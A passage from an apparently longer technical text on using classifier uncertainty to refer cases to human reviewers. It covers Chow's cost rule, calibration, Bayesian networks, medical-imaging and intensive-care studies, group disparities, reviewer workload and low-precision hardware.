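Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers when designing an optimal character-recognition system. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based model of rejection to a paper he published in 1970. The rule is to refer a case when referral has a lower expected cost than every available decision.

Suppose a missed danger costs 20, a false alarm costs 4 and a referral costs 1.5. Correct decisions cost nothing, and the reviewer always decides correctly. If the probability of danger is p, the expected costs are:

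- clearing the case: 20p
- raising the alarm: 4(1 − p)
- referring the case: 1.5

Referral has a lower expected loss than clearing when p is above 0.075, and a lower expected loss than raising the alarm when p is below 0.625. The classifier should therefore refer every case with p between these values.

| Probability of danger | Cost of clearing | Cost of raising the alarm | Cheapest decision |
|---|---|---|---|
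| 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.92 | Clear |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 3.60 | Refer |
| 0.17 | 3.33 | 3.33 | Refer |
| 0.50 | 10.00 | 2.00 | Refer |
| 0.70 | 14.00 | 1.20 | Raise the alarm |

Referral reduces expected loss most at p = 1/6, where the other two decisions each have an expected loss of 3.33. If the loss from a referral were higher than 3.33, referring would never be worthwhile. Reviewers with limited time should start with cases near this probability rather than near 0.5.

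Ranking cases by entropy gives a different order. Entropy is 0.33 nats at p = 0.10 and 0.61 nats at p = 0.70, so a system that refers the highest-entropy cases would start with the second, although only the first is worth referring at these costs. Entropy suits problems where both kinds of error cost the same. The referral rule then reduces to a threshold on the highest class probability. For example, if any error costs 10 and a referral costs 1, the classifier should refer whenever its confidence is below 90%.

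### When the probability is wrong

The rule depends on p being correct. Suppose a group of cases has a true probability of danger of 0.10, but the classifier reports 0.02. The rule clears them at an expected loss of 2.0 each, when referring them would have meant a loss of 1.5. In 1,000 such cases, the system misses about 100 dangerous ones. If the classifier instead reports 0.10 when the true probability is 0.02, the system refers cases at a loss of 1.5 each that it could have cleared at an expected loss of 0.4.

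An error in a predicted probability does no harm if it doesn't move the prediction across the referral threshold of 0.075. For example, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 both lead to referral. But a classifier with a low expected calibration error can still cause harm if its few errors are near the threshold.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the example, moving the lower threshold from 0.075 to 0.01 would catch the cases wrongly reported as 0.02, but it would also refer every case correctly reported as between 0.01 and 0.075. If the classifier's errors are consistent, recalibrating it on labelled cases avoids these extra referrals.

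### Why the averaged probability is usually enough

In a Bayesian neural network, the expected loss from clearing a case is the posterior average of 20p, or 20 times the average p. Two sampled networks that give 0.05 and 0.15 therefore lead to the same decision as two that both give 0.10. Once the average is known, how much the networks disagree makes no difference to a single decision with fixed losses.

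Averaging over the weights still matters because it changes p. In the three-weight classifier from the first section, let label 0 mean danger. At x = 1, the MAP estimate gives danger a probability of 5%, so the rule clears the case. The posterior average gives 18%, so the rule refers it. At x = 3, the probabilities are 0.01% and 9%, so the decisions differ again.

Epistemic uncertainty also helps decide which cases to refer when the reviewer's answer becomes a training label, because labels tend to reduce later losses more where the sampled networks disagree. If a label is expected to reduce later losses by 0.5, the net loss from referral falls to 1.0, and the range of predicted probabilities that justify referral widens to between 0.05 and 0.75.

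Disagreement between the sampled networks can also justify referring an unfamiliar input that would be cleared based on p alone. In *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*, a review of 130 papers on medical imaging, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) note that high uncertainty can reveal anomalies in an image or gaps in the training set.

### Referral in eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and screening programmes look for it in photographs of the eye. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, tested whether MC dropout could select the photographs that a specialist should check. They used 35,126 images for training and validation and 53,576 for testing, all from a public Kaggle competition. They ran each test image through the network repeatedly and referred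 the images whose predicted probability of disease had the largest standard deviation across runs.

The table gives the AUROC for the images the network kept. Here AUROC is the probability that a diseased eye scores higher than a healthy one. Messidor is a separate set of 1,200 images that Leibig and colleagues did not use for training.

| Images and disease level | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
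|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle, more than mild | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor, more than mild | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Britain's National Health Service requires automated screening to detect at least 85% of sight-threatening cases and to clear at least 80% of the others. Leibig and colleagues' networks met this standard after referring 0% to 20% of the images, depending on the network and the data.

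These scores don't count the reviewer's errors. For mild disease on the Kaggle images, the network was about 87% accurate overall and about 90% accurate on the images it kept when it referred 20%. In 1,000 images, it would make about 130 errors, with about 80 among the 800 kept images and 50 among the 200 referred. Referral therefore reduces total errors only if the reviewer gets fewer than about 50 of those 200 wrong. Leibig and colleagues did not test a reviewer, and they cite a report that about 10% of the Kaggle images were ungradable by British standards. A specialist might need a new photograph to do better than the network on such images.

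Indirect evidence suggested that the referred cases were clinically doubtful. At one threshold, nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the kept images. The network processed only one eye at a time, so it could not have used the difference between the two eyes.

### Eye screening in another country

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, compared more methods on the same disease. They trained 50-layer networks on American scans and tested them on 42,670 American scans and 2,929 Indian ones. The Indian scans came from different equipment and were noisier. They referred the scans with the highest total entropy.

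The table below gives accuracy on all scans without referral, and on the half that remained after referral of the half with the most uncertain predictions. The last two columns, calculated from these accuracies, give the share of all errors that were in the referred half. Referring scans at random would put 50% of the errors there.

| Method | Accuracy, American scans | Accuracy, Indian scans | Errors referred, American | Errors referred, Indian |
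|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% → 95.9% | 86.2% → 87.6% | 82% | 55% |
| MC dropout | 90.9% → 97.4% | 86.8% → 88.1% | 86% | 55% |
| Mean-field inference | 85.7% → 94.5% | 84.1% → 92.1% | 81% | 75% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3% → 97.2% | 87.5% → 92.4% | 86% | 70% |

MC dropout was the most accurate of these methods on American scans, but on Indian scans its referrals were only slightly better than random. Mean-field inference started with the lowest accuracy in both countries, yet its uncertainty estimates were the best guide to errors on the Indian scans.

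Referral also lowered the AUROC of most methods on the Indian scans. For the single network, it fell from 0.922 without referral to 0.801 with half the scans referred and 0.554 with 70% referred. Band and colleagues conclude that referral hurt performance there, although accuracy did not fall in the same way. The two scores can diverge when the network gives nearly all the kept scans a low probability of disease. Suppose it keeps 100 scans, gives each a 1% probability of disease, and ten are diseased. Its accuracy is 90%, but its AUROC is 0.5. The ten errors are confident misses, the type of error weighted most heavily above.

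Without referral, nearly every method passed the NHS standard on the Indian scans, so the usual screening test would not have revealed this weakness. Accuracy and the benefit of referral both improved when Band and colleagues also used a set-aside group of 733 labelled Indian scans to choose the training settings. They did not train on these scans. A hospital planning to use a classifier trained on another country's scans therefore has good reason to label several hundred local scans first.

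In another test, the models were trained only on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested on 3,524 scans of severe disease, so every error was a missed case. The single network missed 25.6% of the scans and MC dropout missed 13.6%. After each model referred the half it was most uncertain about, the single network missed 6.8% of the scans it kept and MC dropout missed 0.5%. A clinic could not reproduce this exactly, because it doesn't know in advance which patients have severe disease. It would have to apply one uncertainty threshold to everyone, which might refer far fewer than half of the severe cases.

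### Predicting deaths in intensive care

Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*, used Bayes by Backprop to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The network used 25 features, such as age, blood pressure and potassium level. They trained it on 36,944 cases and tested it on 9,237. They measured uncertainty by the variance of the predicted probability across sampled networks. The most uncertain 20% of the test cases contributed about 20 times as much loss as the most certain 20%.

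Part of the relation between variance and loss is purely mathematical. Numbers between 0 and 1 with mean μ have a variance of at most μ(1 − μ). If the variance is v, the averaged probability must therefore lie between

½ − ½√(1 − 4v) and ½ + ½√(1 − 4v)

A variance of 0.16 limits the average to between 0.2 and 0.8, and the loss to between 0.22 and 1.61 nats. High variance rules out extreme predictions, whether right or wrong. A variance of zero allows any prediction, so the bound gives no protection when all the sampled networks are confidently wrong.

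A high loss also doesn't mean that a doctor would predict better. A perfectly calibrated prediction of a 50% risk has an expected loss of 0.693 nats, 22 times that for a 0.5% risk, so a ratio of about 20 could occur without any faulty predictions. The cost rule assumed that the reviewer decides correctly, but no doctor can know whether a patient with a 50% risk will die. Referral might still help if the doctor has information that isn't in the 25 features, but Ruhe and colleagues did not test this.

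Ruhe and colleagues also trained a gradient-boosting model, which combines many decision trees, on the same patients as their Bayesian network. The tree model had a lower total loss, and the network's uncertainty separated the tree model's low-loss predictions from its high-loss ones. These results suggest that a hospital could keep the tree model as its classifier and add the Bayesian network only to choose cases for referral. However, Ruhe and colleagues could not explain why the network's uncertainty carried over to the tree model, or when it would fail to.

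### Network attacks and driving

In *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification*, Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023) classified records of computer-network traffic as benign or as one of six kinds of attack. An ordinary neural network was 91.8% accurate, a variational Bayesian neural network 96.6%, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, 98.3%.

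Withholding more of the uncertain records kept raising accuracy on the rest for the Bayesian network and the random forest. For the ordinary network, accuracy rose at first but fell at high rejection rates, because some of its most confident answers were wrong. The Bayesian treatment may not be the only reason for this difference, since only the ordinary network used batch normalisation.

High rejection rates are also the least practical part of the comparison. The test set had about 3.4 million records, so withholding even 10% would give security analysts about 338,000 records to check. Talpini and colleagues did not measure how well analysts would handle them. At low rejection rates, accuracy rose for all the methods.

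Uncertainty was more clearly useful for choosing which records to label. Choosing records by mutual information let the Bayesian network match its full-data performance with about 11% of the training data, and worked better than choosing by total entropy or at random. Ordinary networks needed about 35% of the data. The random forest needed only about 10%, even with randomly selected records, so choosing a better model saved as much labelling as using a good measure of epistemic uncertainty.

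A driving system has no time to consult a person about each object, so referral would have to mean an automatic response such as slowing down. In the test of a laser-scan detector described earlier, Zhang and colleagues' ten-pass Laplace method would have produced about 35 warnings per scan. A car that slowed for each warning would rarely drive at normal speed. To apply the cost rule, the system would need the probability that a box is wrong in a way that affects the car's path, and the cost of braking unnecessarily.

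### Is plain softmax confidence good enough?

The least computationally demanding way to choose cases for referral is to use the softmax output of one ordinary network. Lambert and colleagues object that softmax doesn't account for uncertainty about the weights. The cost rule doesn't need a separate measure of that uncertainty, though, so averaging over the weights is useful here only if it gives better probabilities or at least ranks the cases better.

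In Leibig and colleagues' study, referring images by the entropy of a single prediction, with dropout turned off, improved AUROC less than referring them by MC dropout uncertainty. For mild disease on the Kaggle images, referring up to about 30% by single-prediction entropy was worse than referring images at random. They attribute this to poor calibration, but temperature scaling would not have fixed it because, with two classes, it changes the confidence values without changing their order. The entropy of the averaged dropout prediction worked about as well as the standard deviation of the dropout predictions, which fits the argument that the average is usually enough.

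In Band and colleagues' tests, whether a Bayesian method did better than a single network depended on the method. On severe disease, MC dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half the scans, while the single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. But with half the scans referred, the single network was 93.2% accurate on the rest, compared with 89.8% for the deep ensemble and 86.7% for mean-field inference. Accuracy varied by several percentage points between training runs, so the gap between the single network and the ensemble may be due to chance.

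The intensive-care comparison gave mixed results for ordinary patients. The Bayesian network's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.837 for detecting errors, compared with 0.797 for an ordinary network's confidence. The ordinary network had a higher area under the precision–recall curve (0.377 compared with 0.326), a measure that favors flagging errors without also flagging many correct predictions. A doctor who can check only a few patients may care more about the second measure.

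The Bayesian network had a larger advantage for patients unlike those in the training data. Ruhe and colleagues excluded 7,821 newborns from training and then tested the network on them, replacing obvious differences such as age and weight with training averages. The network's mean uncertainty rose by about 230%. This uncertainty separated newborns from other patients with an AUROC of 0.759, whereas the ordinary network's confidence did no better than chance, at 0.498.

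Talpini and colleagues found a similar gap for three kinds of attack left out of training. The AUROC for recognising these attacks as unknown was 0.75 with the ordinary network's entropy and 0.84 with the Bayesian network. It rose to 0.91 when they modified the Bayesian network to be more uncertain about records whose internal representation was far from the training data. The random forest reached 0.90 without a posterior over network weights.

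In eye screening, computing time is a weak reason to prefer softmax confidence, because the repeated passes took Leibig and colleagues only about 200 milliseconds per image. An intrusion detector that has to keep up with live traffic has less time. For intrusion detection, the random forest is a stronger baseline than softmax confidence, since it was more accurate than the Bayesian network on known traffic and better than the unmodified version of that network at recognising these three attacks.

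## When does acting on uncertainty make a system worse?

Referring uncertain cases to a person or fallback system improves the overall system if the classifier is uncertain about the cases it would get wrong, and if the person or fallback does better on them. Selective classifiers are usually tested by their accuracy on the cases they answer, which can rise even when one of these conditions fails, so the test can fail to reveal the harm.

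### Groups that gain less, or lose

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained classifiers on five data sets that each contain a misleading clue. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

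Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as Jones and colleagues withheld the least confident answers, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often gained less than others or lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are logically related, answering only the most confident half raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the worst group was blond men, who made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Their accuracy fell as the classifier withheld more answers.

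To explain this, Jones and colleagues give every prediction a margin. For a two-class classifier that assigns its chosen class the probability p, the size of the margin is ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). The margin is positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong. A classifier with threshold τ withholds every answer with a margin between −τ and τ. If F is the cumulative distribution of the margins in a group, accuracy on the answered cases is

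A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ))

Suppose the margins in each of three groups are Gaussian with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1 withholds every answer with confidence below 88%.

| Mean margin of the group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, answered cases | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

If 90% of cases come from the first group and 10% from the last, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 91% while the last group's accuracy drops by eight points. The second and third groups have the same referral rate, so someone monitoring that rate could not tell which of them the threshold harms.

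Jones and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for symmetric margin distributions if the logarithm of F is concave below the mean, as it is for Gaussians and many other distributions. Raising the threshold then steadily improves a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts at 50% or more, and steadily worsens it otherwise. The theorem fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%. It does not cover the X-rays, where the worst group had a long tail of confident errors and its accuracy started above 50%, rose, and then fell.

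Gaps can widen even when every group improves. As a benchmark, Jones and colleagues imagined a classifier that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but withholds them without regard to group. If the worst group starts above 50%, it can match this benchmark at every threshold only if

f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ e_others / e_worst

where e is a group's initial error rate and f(0) is the density of its margins at zero, where withholding begins. With error rates of 5% and 40%, the worst group needs at least eight times the density of barely confident predictions that the others have. The standard classifiers fell well short of the benchmark.

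MC dropout gave similar results and did slightly worse than softmax confidence. But the image networks applied dropout only before the last layer, so this is weak evidence about methods that model uncertainty in all the weights. Deep ensembles have a related problem. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) found that ensembles improved performance more for some groups than others on facial and medical images, and traced this to differences in how much the members' predictions varied within each group. In the earlier calculation with five predictors, averaging cut the error variance by 8% when the errors had a correlation of 0.9 and by 40% when it was 0.5. If the errors had these correlations in two groups of patients, the same ensemble would help the second group far more.

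### Remedies for unequal referral

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the network to minimise the loss of whichever group currently had the highest loss. This made the groups' accuracies more equal before any answers were withheld. Withholding answers then improved accuracy for the worst group at about the benchmark rate, though small gaps remained on two data sets. This training needs a group label for every example, which a hospital may not have. Schweighofer and colleagues instead adjusted the decisions of a trained ensemble to reduce differences between groups, and found this particularly effective because ensembles' probabilities are better calibrated.

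Changing the confidence score takes fewer resources but is unreliable. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three pretrained models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. One data set, Waterbirds, places land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. With a threshold meant to answer 80% of cases, and images ranked by the difference between the two highest class scores, the models answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often for the least-answered group than they did overall. Ranking by the highest score alone cut this gap to 4–6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

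The same change failed on NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in six contexts. It raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points and barely changed the coverage gap for one of the models. For that model, mixing random noise into the original score worked better. An engineer therefore has to measure both coverage and error for each group on the data the system is intended for.

Forcing the classifier to answer every case is not a general solution. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) agrees that withholding low-confidence predictions disproportionately affects small subgroups, but cites a proof by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier that must answer every case cannot always satisfy criteria such as equal error rates across groups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext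 for deferring decisions about people it would rather not serve. Recording how long each group waits and what reviewers decide would make this easier to detect.

### Confidence about unfamiliar inputs

Referral also fails if the classifier is confident about inputs unlike its training data. A more exact posterior does not necessarily fix this. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows why with a thought experiment. Suppose a model can represent only two functions, which differ at every input, and one of them generates the training data. Once the data identify that function, the model has no epistemic uncertainty left, even in regions with no data. If the true relation is different in those regions, the model will be confidently wrong there.

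The prior determines where uncertainty remains. For example, suppose two models are fitted to a single observation at x = 1, with noise variance 0.01. The first is a straight line through the origin whose slope has a standard Gaussian prior. The second is a Gaussian process with prior variance 1, where outputs whose inputs are a distance d apart have correlation exp(−d²/2).

| Input | Variance, straight line | Variance, Gaussian process |
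|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

Both posteriors are exact. The straight-line model is certain at x = 0 because all its lines pass through the origin, and it is as confident at x = −1 as at the observation. The Gaussian process becomes less certain farther from the training points, as in SNGP, because its posterior variance is a constant minus a term that is large only near those points.

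D'Angelo and Henning found that infinitely wide ReLU networks lack both properties behind this behaviour. Their prior variance changes with the input, and the correlation between two outputs does not simply reflect the distance between the inputs. D'Angelo and Henning also sampled networks of ordinary width with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found similar uncertainty on the same two-dimensional problem, so a poor approximation is unlikely to be the only cause. ReLU posteriors can still be uncertain away from data, as with Foong and colleagues' two clusters, or too uncertain, as with the always-zero pixels.

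They also trained infinitely wide ReLU networks to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 examples per pair. In one case, the most uncertain digit in the test set had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Any threshold low enough to refer that picture would also refer some ordinary digits. This compares only two extreme images, so it does not show how often the method would confuse clothing with digits.

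A system that relies on low uncertainty would classify such pictures automatically, so the mistakes would not appear among the referred cases. Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing a different architecture. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine units, or with units that respond only near a chosen centre, behave much more like the Gaussian process in the table. With the centred units, however, uncertainty falls again far from the origin. Their demonstrations use low-dimensional problems, and they expect the link between variance and data density to weaken as the number of input dimensions grows.

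Changing the prior over the weights is another way to control uncertainty. In one example, models with two different priors fitted the same data well but gave very different uncertainty away from it. Researchers have built priors over weights that reproduce a chosen Gaussian process, but engineers must specify the region where the priors should match it. The posterior is most useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs when engineers can't describe them all in advance, which also makes that region hard to choose.

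Uncertainty far from the data can also conflict with accuracy. On data from a repeating curve, a Gaussian process with a periodic prior had a mean test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for one with a distance-based prior, though both errors varied considerably. The periodic model's uncertainty stayed low outside the training range because its prior implies that the pattern continues, which is dangerous if the pattern changes there.

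D'Angelo and Henning suggest testing a network by generating inputs for which it reports low uncertainty. If the generated inputs don't resemble the training data, low uncertainty is not a safe reason to skip review. This test can reveal problems that a fixed set of unfamiliar images would miss. However, searching the space of possible photographs is much harder than searching a two-dimensional input space.

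### More referrals than reviewers can handle

A classifier that correctly becomes uncertain can still overwhelm its reviewers. Suppose a screening service handles 10,000 cases a day and refers those above a fixed uncertainty threshold to reviewers. If a new camera raises the share above the threshold from 5% to 30%, reviewers see 3,000 cases a day instead of 500. If the uncertainty scores are Gaussian, an upward shift of 1.1 standard deviations is enough to cause this increase.

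*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) provides evidence that the referral rate depends on who uses the system. Its models predict students' answers to questions and withhold predictions below a single confidence threshold, set to withhold about 20%. They withheld 15–18% of predictions for students in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in years 9 to 11. The rates varied less by gender, from 19% to 22%. A service that moved from the younger students to the older ones could go from about 1,650 referrals per 10,000 predictions to about 2,550. Both age groups came from the same data set, so this is a milder change than a new camera.

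The eye-screening studies in the previous section mostly referred a fixed share of the scans, such as the most uncertain half. This design shows how well uncertainty ranks the cases, but not how the workload might change. The same uncertainty threshold could have produced very different numbers of referrals on the Indian and American scans.

If reviewers can check only 500 cases a day, the service in the example would add 2,500 cases to its backlog every day. The delay also raises the cost of each referral, which weakens the case for referring under the cost rule. The service could instead refer only the 500 most uncertain cases each day, but it would automatically answer the other 2,500, which it would previously have referred as too uncertain.

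A sudden rise in referrals is useful as an alarm. If each case independently has a 5% chance of referral, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 22 and would exceed 570 by chance on fewer than one day in 1,000. The service could respond by switching to a slower manual procedure and labelling a sample of the new cases. The alarm would miss unfamiliar inputs on which the classifier stays confident.

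### What people do with the warning

Even with enough time, a reviewer may not decide better than the classifier. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of involving a person when a prediction is uncertain. Selective abstention hides the prediction, so the person decides unaided. Selective friction shows it with a yellow flag. The paper applies both to decisions about loans and the risk of reoffending, where nobody knows the true outcome at the time of the decision.

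As with referral in eye screening, hiding the prediction reduces errors only if people decide better without it. Loan applicants with uncertain predictions also wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that if these disadvantages fall mainly on one demographic group, the policy may be unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

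Poor calibration within a group can cause such an imbalance. Suppose the system flags every prediction with an entropy above 0.9 bits, which corresponds to a default risk between about 32% and 68%. An applicant with a true risk of 25% should not be flagged, but if the model overestimates risk for this applicant's group and reports 35%, the system flags the application.

Sargeant and colleagues consider the flag legally preferable because the person still sees the prediction, but they are unsure whether the flag improves decisions. They cite research in which people struggled to interpret displayed uncertainty and sometimes made worse decisions. Other studies they cite found that people often follow incorrect recommendations, and are more likely to accept a recommendation, right or wrong, when it comes with an explanation.

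A warning can do harm by making people reject correct predictions. In a decision between two options, overriding the model corrects an error if the model was wrong and creates one if it was right, so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of the overridden predictions were wrong. If the model is right in 65% of flagged cases and an officer overrides 200 of them at random, the officer corrects about 70 errors and creates about 130. To do better, the officer needs information that the model lacks, such as an explanation for a missed payment. A trial should therefore compare the decisions people make with a flagged prediction, with the same prediction unflagged, and with no prediction.

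### Delay and low-precision hardware

Sampling the weights can make an answer arrive too late. Running thirty 20-millisecond passes in sequence takes 600 milliseconds, about six times as long as a car's detector may have for each image. Parallel passes reduce the delay but need more hardware.

Klein replaces the repeated passes with one "probabilistic forward pass" through a variational network. Each layer receives a mean and a variance for every input and calculates a mean and a variance for every output. If a weight has mean μ and variance σ², and its input independently has mean m and variance v, their product has

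mean μm and variance σ²m² + μ²v + σ²v

Adding these over a unit's inputs gives the mean and variance of the sum. The method then approximates the non-linear function's output with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For a ReLU unit whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, the output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The Gaussian is a rough fit because the true output is exactly zero half the time and never negative. Klein reports that this method, with code optimised for embedded ARM processors, was several orders of magnitude faster than a naive implementation of sampling. He also describes experimental optical hardware that uses natural fluctuations in light to generate random numbers, so the device itself does the sampling.

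Storing numbers with fewer bits also saves memory and time, but it can damage the uncertainty estimates before it affects accuracy. Borras, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* by reducing the precision of the weights' means, standard deviations and random samples in a small variational network trained on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits. The AUROC columns measure how well the network's uncertainty separated pictures of clothing from digits, and ambiguous digits from clear ones.

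| Bits per number | Accuracy on clear digits | AUROC, clothing | AUROC, ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 97.6% | 0.847 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 97.3% | 0.864 | 0.962 |
| 3 | 96.8% | 0.747 | 0.949 |
| 2 | 10.2% | Predictions collapsed | Predictions collapsed |

At three bits, the network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy but became much worse at detecting clothing. It also did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty well. An engineer who checked only accuracy would probably accept this network. But some of the differences may be due to chance. Reducing only the samples' precision to four bits, which should be less damaging than reducing everything, gave a clothing AUROC of 0.754.

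The weights' standard deviations need particular care because they can be very small. With four bits, evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 are about 0.067 apart, so standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.03 both become zero. Those weights no longer vary, so the network loses their contribution to epistemic uncertainty. Borras and colleagues avoid this by spacing the levels logarithmically. They also found that SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU, kept the two kinds of uncertainty more distinct.

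Four-bit storage takes an eighth of the memory of 32-bit storage. A variational network stores two numbers per weight, so the four-bit version needs as much memory for its weights as an ordinary eight-bit network. Eight-bit results for larger networks are encouraging. According to Borras and colleagues, J.-L. Lin and colleagues ran variational networks up to 6.9 times faster on a server processor in 2023, with little change in accuracy or calibration on ImageNet. If the delay fell by the same factor, the thirty passes would take 87 milliseconds, still longer than four ordinary passes. The safest way to test a compressed network is to repeat the uncertainty measurements on the version that will run in the device.

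### Deliberately altered inputs

Attackers can also use adversarial examples, which the deep ensemble recipe can include in training. Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that averaging over a posterior resists attacks that follow the slope of the loss, because the slopes of different sampled networks can cancel. If two networks have slopes of 2 and −2 in some direction, their average is zero, so the attacker gets no guidance. If the slopes are 2 and 1, the average is 1.5 and the attack can still work.

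Carbone and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns an idealised limit, so it does not guarantee that the slopes cancel in a network of practical size. Feng and colleagues reported in 2024 that Bayesian networks were not robust in practice. Both findings can be correct, but the second matters more to an engineer deploying a network. If an altered input produces a confident wrong answer, the system won't refer it, so low uncertainty is not evidence that the input is unaltered.
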